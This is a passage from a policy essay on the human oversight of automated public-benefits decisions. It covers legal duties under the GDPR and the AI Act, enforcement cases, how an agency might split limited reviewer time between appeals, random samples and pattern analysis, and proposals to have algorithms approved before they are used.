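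Workers must rely on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to bring these cases. The civil penalty is 500 dollars per violation. If only one violation in 50 led to a penalty, the expected penalty would be 10 dollars per violation, less than the cost of an hour of interviews. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which may matter more to a large employer.

### What authorities have actually tested

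The laws differ in how easily someone can comply without understanding anything.

| Duty | Evidence that could pass a superficial check | Evidence that the overseer understands |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement under GDPR Article 22 | A reviewer's name on each file | Her reasons for disagreeing with the system in some cases and agreeing in others |
| AI Act Article 14 | A manual, a training certificate and a stop button | The share of planted errors she catches at her normal workload |
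| Two-person biometric check | Two entries in a log | Two judgments made before either person saw the other's |
| Systemic duties for large platforms | A risk report and a signed audit | An auditor's own error count from a random sample |
| SB 947 | A note that the reviewer confirmed the data | Evidence from a source the system didn't use |

Nobody can yet say which column authorities will prefer under the AI Act's high-risk duties or SB 947, because neither set of duties applies before 2027. The AI Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover when providers or deployers breach their duties, but each member state decides whether, and how much, public authorities can be fined. A benefits agency in one country might therefore face no fine for inadequate oversight for which a private firm would be fined millions.

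Courts have had longer to interpret the GDPR. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the removals, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because the company hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. The court thus took the reviewers' competence into account as well as their presence, but it didn't need to measure how many mistaken removals they would have caught.

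Data protection authorities have also punished organisations for leaving people without a way to challenge decisions. Italy's authority fined the delivery company Foodinho 2.6 million euros in 2021, partly because riders couldn't properly obtain human intervention or contest its algorithms' decisions. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros after it failed to adequately explain why its software had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit.

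Regulators have sometimes looked deeper by examining whole systems, but they have acted late. The Dutch Data Protection Authority examined how the childcare benefits system selected people, as well as how officials handled individual files. It fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros in December 2021, almost a year after the government had resigned over the scandal.

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has examined both appeals and risk assessments. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain their appeals or attach evidence, so even an attentive reviewer might lack a decisive fact. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's risk assessment didn't adequately address the harm its design could do, because the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time children spend on the app at night.

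## How should limited attention be divided between cases and the system?

Most of these laws let an agency decide how its reviewers spend their time. Reviewers who only read appeals correct errors for people who complain but learn little about anyone else, while if they all study statistics, nobody looks at the fruit picker's refusal. An agency with too few reviewers for both jobs has to decide how much of each to do.

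### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have long studied a similar choice. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways the US Congress can oversee agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With a "fire alarm", it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress's apparent neglect of oversight was really a sensible preference for fire alarms. Patrols take up legislators' time and often find problems that no voter minds. With alarms, other people look for the problems, and legislators get credit for helping them.

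An alarm is useful only if somebody responds to it. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that a legislator still has to choose to intervene, and that researchers know far less about these choices than about the procedures. Members of Congress do respond to some individual complaints. Krass's *Congressional Intervention in Agency Adjudication* describes the inquiries they send to agencies about particular cases, including veterans' appeals. Such an inquiry may help a veteran who writes to her representative, but not a veteran with the same problem who doesn't know to write.

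Complaints in general are as unrepresentative as Mashaw found appeals to be. People also don't complain when they don't know that the agency has wronged them. A foreign-born claimant who is asked for extra documents, for example, can't tell from his own letter that other people don't have to send them.

Counting complaints can point an agency to the wrong problem. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1,000 office workers and 2,000 seasonal workers. If 30% of the office workers complain but only 5% of the seasonal workers do, the agency gets 300 complaints from office workers and 100 from seasonal workers.

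A rise in complaints is hard to interpret too. *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, by CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans, reports that supplemental claims, in which veterans ask for a new decision based on new evidence, rose from 50,102 in fiscal year 2019 to 685,669 in 2025. About half brought the veteran at least some relief. But a 2022 law had added millions of claims about toxic exposure, and a decision that changes because of new evidence wasn't necessarily wrong when it was made. To find out whether decisions had got worse, someone would have to patrol, checking decisions whether or not anyone had complained about them.

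### Five instruments

The benefits agency has at least five ways to use its reviewers.

| Instrument | Purpose | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Correct a decision that someone contests | A workload the agency can't control | People who don't complain, and benefits wrongly granted |
| Risk-based selection | Find more errors per review | Building and testing the warning flags | Errors that the flags don't describe |
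| Random-sample review | Estimate how often the system errs | Many reviews of correct decisions | Very rare faults, and most of the people affected |
| Escalation rule | Turn repeated reversals into an investigation of the system | Investigations that find nothing | Faults that nobody appeals |
| Human benchmark | Compare the software with officials | Deciding claims from scratch | Mistakes that both make |

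An agency that wants an accurate error rate should review files at random, but one that wants to correct as many errors as possible should choose the most suspicious files. Agencies don't always know which of these goals they are pursuing. Ames and colleagues studied quality assurance at three US agencies and found deep ambiguities in what officials meant it to do.

Software can help with that choice. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) describes a tool at the US Social Security Administration that flags possible errors in judges' draft decisions. Another tool identifies claims so likely to succeed that the agency may be able to skip a full hearing.

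Reviewers who open only flagged files will find only the kinds of error the flags cover. If the agency then uses those findings to improve the flags, it creates the same feedback loop as police do when they patrol where they have already recorded crime. The agency also needs to review some randomly chosen files to discover what the flags miss.

### How many reversals are too many?

An escalation rule connects the two levels of oversight by requiring someone to investigate the system once officials have reversed enough decisions of the same kind. Deciding how many reversals should trigger an investigation is difficult.

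Suppose officials normally reverse an average of three decisions a month under each of the agency's 200 rules. The monthly counts will vary by chance even if nothing is wrong. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, investigating every rule with eight or more reversals in a month would lead to two or three needless investigations a month. Raising the threshold to ten would reduce that to about one every four or five months.

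Suppose one rule develops a fault that triples its reversals to an average of nine. The agency then has a 68% chance of investigating in the first month if the threshold is eight, but only a 41% chance if it is ten. The higher threshold saves investigators' time but leaves some faults in place for longer.

A single reversal should be enough to prompt a review of the system when it rests on a legal ground that applies to everyone, as the unheeded Robodebt rulings did. A sensible rule would send any such reversal straight to the people in charge of the software.

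*Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a Center for Democracy and Technology brief on AI in public benefits, points out that those people need the power to modify a system, suspend it or end its use. They also have to hear from the staff who handle individual cases, and Gaube and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could monitor this communication.

Without that connection, an agency can run both patrols and alarms and learn little from either. The veterans' board had both, but GAO found that its study of the causes of errors was incomplete.

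### Claims that only people decide

An agency that automates all its decisions soon has no human decisions to compare them with. Engstrom and Ho therefore propose "prospective benchmarking", in which an agency that adopts an AI tool still has people decide a random set of cases in the ordinary way. The Social Security Administration, for instance, could switch off its error-flagging software for some cases and compare the results with those from cases where it was on.

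The random choice matters because branches that volunteer to use a tool may have more committed managers, and so make fewer errors regardless of the tool. The administration had faced this problem when it tried to evaluate another tool, which groups similar cases together, by comparing branches that adopted it voluntarily with branches that refused.

A random benchmark is also harder to manipulate than a performance score. Engstrom and Ho give the example of Sunnyvale, a California city that President Clinton praised in 1993 for measuring everything its government did. When its performance index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that didn't help, it abandoned the index.

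The benefits agency could learn even more from its reserved claims by having the software decide them too, without showing officials its answers. Suppose there are 1,000 such claims, each to be granted or refused. The software gets 5% wrong, the officials get 10% wrong, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree about 140 claims, with the software wrong in 45 and the official wrong in 95. A panel of specialists could find 45 of the software's 50 errors by studying only those 140 claims. It would miss the other five because the official made the same error, so the two decisions agreed.

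Real officials would share more mistakes with the software than this. Engstrom and Ho warn that staff who are used to a tool may look only for the problems it flags, even when it is switched off. They suggest including people who worked for many years before it was introduced, although an agency will eventually run out of them. Officials who fear for their jobs may search unusually hard for errors the software can't detect, while those who like it may judge it leniently. Both would be harder to get away with if officials worked in teams.

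The reserved cases also show whether the software is getting worse as circumstances change, set a standard for contractors who won't reveal how their product works, and keep officials in practice at deciding claims. Engstrom and Ho leave open how many cases to reserve, how often to repeat the comparison and who should decide to retire a tool. They doubt that agencies will make these comparisons voluntarily, since officials have little incentive to look for failures, and suggest that Congress, the president or the courts could require them to.

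### A budget for 20 reviewers

Suppose the benefits agency has 20 reviewers who each work 1,650 hours a year. Together they have 33,000 hours, enough to spend 12 minutes on each of 165,000 decisions, about a sixth of the agency's million. The agency could divide that time as follows.

| Use | Equivalent number of reviews | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Studying patterns | 16,500 | 3,300 |
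| Appeals and flagged cases | 128,500 | 25,700 |

A sample of 20,000 is far larger than the agency needs to estimate its overall error rate, but it can also show changes in the error rates of small groups. It would contain about 400 seasonal workers. If an update raised the error rate on their claims from 10% to 20%, reviewers who catch half of the errors would find about 20 before the update and 40 after it. The agency could also use some of the review time for a human benchmark, in which people decide claims from scratch. Deciding 1,000 claims this way, at an hour each, would take as long as 5,000 ordinary reviews.

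The value of the largest item depends on how well the flags pick out wrong decisions. If 5% of the appealed and flagged decisions are wrong, the agency would do just as well picking decisions at random. The next table compares this with a rate of 15%, using the reviewer from the earlier example, who corrects half of the wrong decisions she reads and wrongly overturns 5% of the right ones.

| | 5% of these decisions are wrong | 15% of these decisions are wrong |
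|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among the 128,500 | 6,425 | 19,275 |
| Errors corrected | 3,213 | 9,638 |
| New errors created | 6,104 | 5,461 |
| Overall effect | 2,891 more errors | 4,177 fewer errors |

The quality of the flags determines whether the same people, working equally hard, do harm or good. An agency in the first column should therefore improve its flags before it hires anyone. Until then, it should still hear appeals, which people have a right to, but spend the rest of its reviewers' time elsewhere.

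The random sample shows which column the agency is in. Reviewers who recognise half of the errors and raise no false alarms would report errors in 2.5% of the random files. If they report errors in 7.5% of the flagged files, the flags are working. Even then, more than 30,000 of the year's 50,000 wrong decisions are in files that nobody appealed or flagged.

The 3,300 hours are enough for two full-time analysts to study patterns. If they reviewed flagged files instead, 15% of which were wrong, they would correct about 1,240 errors. If they found and repaired the faulty income rule, they would prevent 10,000 errors in the next year alone. Studying patterns is therefore the better use of their time if they have more than about a 12% chance of finding and fixing a fault of that size each year. With the poor flags, a 4% chance would be enough.

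This advantage will probably shrink, because analysts tend to find the largest faults first. It also disappears if they spend their time on figures that don't help reduce errors. One example is the veterans' board's accuracy rate, which Ames calls an "essentially arbitrary number" in Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019).

Appeals are the main threat to this budget. They have deadlines and the analysts' work doesn't, so managers will be tempted to move the analysts to appeals in a busy month. If a faulty rule caused the extra appeals, moving the analysts would delay its discovery. The agency should therefore reserve the analysts' hours in advance. If its decisions depend on one another, it may also have to lower all these review numbers, because fewer, longer reviews work better for such decisions.

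### Making the system easier to oversee

The budget takes the software as it is, but the agency could also change it to make it easier to oversee. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) argues that reviewers at the end of a process come too late, because others have already chosen the system's goals, data and trade-offs. Santoro wants governments to build limits into systems before using them. These limits would restrict what a system may optimise and what data it may use, and set conditions under which it must hand a case to a person, be retrained or be shut down.

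The most basic change is to use a simpler model. Researchers have long disagreed about how much this reduces accuracy. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that simple, readable models are generally not the most accurate. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin replied that when the data consists of meaningful variables, such as age or number of convictions, simple and complex models often don't differ significantly in accuracy. One of her examples is a model that uses three short rules to predict rearrest from only a person's age, sex and number of previous offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a Florida county.

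Benefit claims consist largely of data of this kind, which favours Rudin's side, but her examples don't guarantee that a readable model will do as well on the agency's claims. The agency would have to build one and compare. If the readable model were wrong in 6% of cases instead of 5%, it would make 10,000 more errors a year, so it would be the better choice only if it let overseers find and repair faults that cause at least that many. Green adds that, according to several studies, the most accurate algorithm doesn't always lead to the best decisions when people work with algorithms. The agency should therefore compare the final decisions made with each model, not just the models' predictions.

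Designers can make the most important choices visible even in a complicated system. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) calls for "contestable design", which exposes the features and settings that depend on value judgments and keeps people involved as the system develops. In the old income rule, for instance, the number of months used to estimate a year's wages could be a labelled setting that caseworkers can see and question.

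Removing links between decisions keeps errors from spreading. If each programme asked a family separately for its household size, one wrong record couldn't affect three benefits. But families would have to fill in more forms and might make new mistakes. A cheaper step is to improve the data when it is first collected. Engstrom and Ho note that US agencies have spent heavily on software that interprets free text, such as applicants' descriptions of their previous jobs, when a standard form might cost less in the long run.

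Limiting the number of decisions per day would prevent the software from making decisions faster than reviewers can check them, but it would also cause delays, which can be severe. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that some US states received up to 33 times their normal number of unemployment claims during the pandemic. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their benefits. A strict limit would have made those waits longer, so an agency that adopts one needs a plan for emergencies.

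Delay can also be useful if it affects only the harmful part of a decision. Suppose the agency stops 10,000 people's payments each year, 2,000 of them wrongly, and decides to continue every payment for two weeks so that people can object. If two weeks' benefit is 200 euros, the agency will pay 1.6 million euros a year to people who aren't entitled to it, but the other 2,000 people will have a chance to correct the mistake before they miss a rent payment. The agency should probably accept this cost, since trying to recover the money could create the kind of debts that ruined families in the Dutch scandal.

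Automatic stops work faster than any reviewer, but they miss problems that barely change the figure they track. Suppose the software decides 4,000 claims a day and normally refuses 23%. A stop that triggers when the daily rate moves more than two percentage points would go off by chance less than once a year. But if only about 80 of the daily claims come from seasonal workers, a jump in their refusal rate from 30% to 60% would raise the overall rate by just 0.6 points, too little to trigger the stop. The stop might also trigger when the rate changes for a legitimate reason, such as a frost that leads thousands of people to claim at once, and delay their money when they most need it.

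A stop of this kind doesn't help if a system causes harm while working as intended. Santoro imagines a city that lets a single platform manage traffic, energy, policing and budgets. Over time the platform moves investment towards districts that already do well and sends more police to those with more recorded crime. None of its decisions is clearly wrong, since each serves the goals the city gave it. To prevent this, people have to debate those goals before the platform goes live.

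### Evidence and approval before use

Green would require such a debate. He proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight", under which an agency must justify a high-stakes algorithm and get it approved before using it.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses should be forbidden however accurate the algorithm is, and Green suggests police facial recognition, among others. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm must be open to inspection and have passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, which should be stricter when more is at stake.

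| | The decision needs little discretion, such as adding up wages | The decision needs much discretion, such as judging whether someone had a good reason to miss an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | Officials decide most or all cases, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Officials decide most or all cases, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | Officials decide alone |

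If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also has to show that this improves decisions and that people can do the oversight it expects of them. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find the worst problems, then experiments with the officials who will use the system. Spatola suggests testing whether careful scrutiny is realistic under time pressure and whether people still notice failures after using the system repeatedly. The report must also explain how the agency will later monitor its staff's use of the algorithm, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

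In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the algorithm. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a version of the "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and responds to them in its final version.

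One of Green's reasons is that responsibility should lie with the people who choose the system. After a facial recognition error led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under Green's proposal, the department would have had to defend its decision to use such a system.

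The main objections concern delay, cost and capacity. Ho and colleagues warn that demanding too much evidence in advance can paralyse an agency. Keeping the existing system isn't a safe default, since US agencies handled nearly half of their food assistance refusals in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. Ho and colleagues also warn that laboratory tests may reveal little about how a system performs with real claimants. Engstrom and Ho similarly doubt that notice and comment can reveal how an algorithm will perform in operation.

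A small agency may not have the researchers to run experiments, and a city council may struggle to judge the results. Green would limit his process to uses above some threshold of importance, but he doesn't say what the threshold is. Ho and colleagues want the amount of testing to depend on the risk. Software that digitises documents might need only accuracy tests and spot checks, while software that decides claims would need tests for bias, field experiments and continuous monitoring. Ho and colleagues would also waive the full requirements for small pilots that have a reliable fallback.

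They argue that regular evaluation is feasible because the US tax authority already does it, by recording calls to its help lines and reviewing a random sample. In 2023 the agency reported that 91.4% of its answers about tax law were accurate.

The earlier choice between officials who get 10% of a million claims wrong each year and software that gets 5% wrong can also illustrate the dispute over delay. Suppose the only source for the 5% figure is the company that sells the software. If the company is right, waiting a year for approval causes 50,000 avoidable errors. If the software really gets 20% wrong, using it untested for a year causes 100,000 more errors than the officials would make. If these are the only possibilities, and a year of testing would reveal which is true, waiting is better when the chance that the error rate is 20% is more than one in three.

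The agency can improve on both options by running the software in the background for three months while officials keep deciding every claim. The test harms no claimant directly, and if the software is good, the delay leads to about 12,500 avoidable errors instead of 50,000. The council would then vote on evidence from real claims, which answers much of the objection to laboratory tests. But since officials never see the software's recommendations during the test, the test can't show whether they would notice the wrong ones. The agency would still need Green's experiments with officials to find that out.
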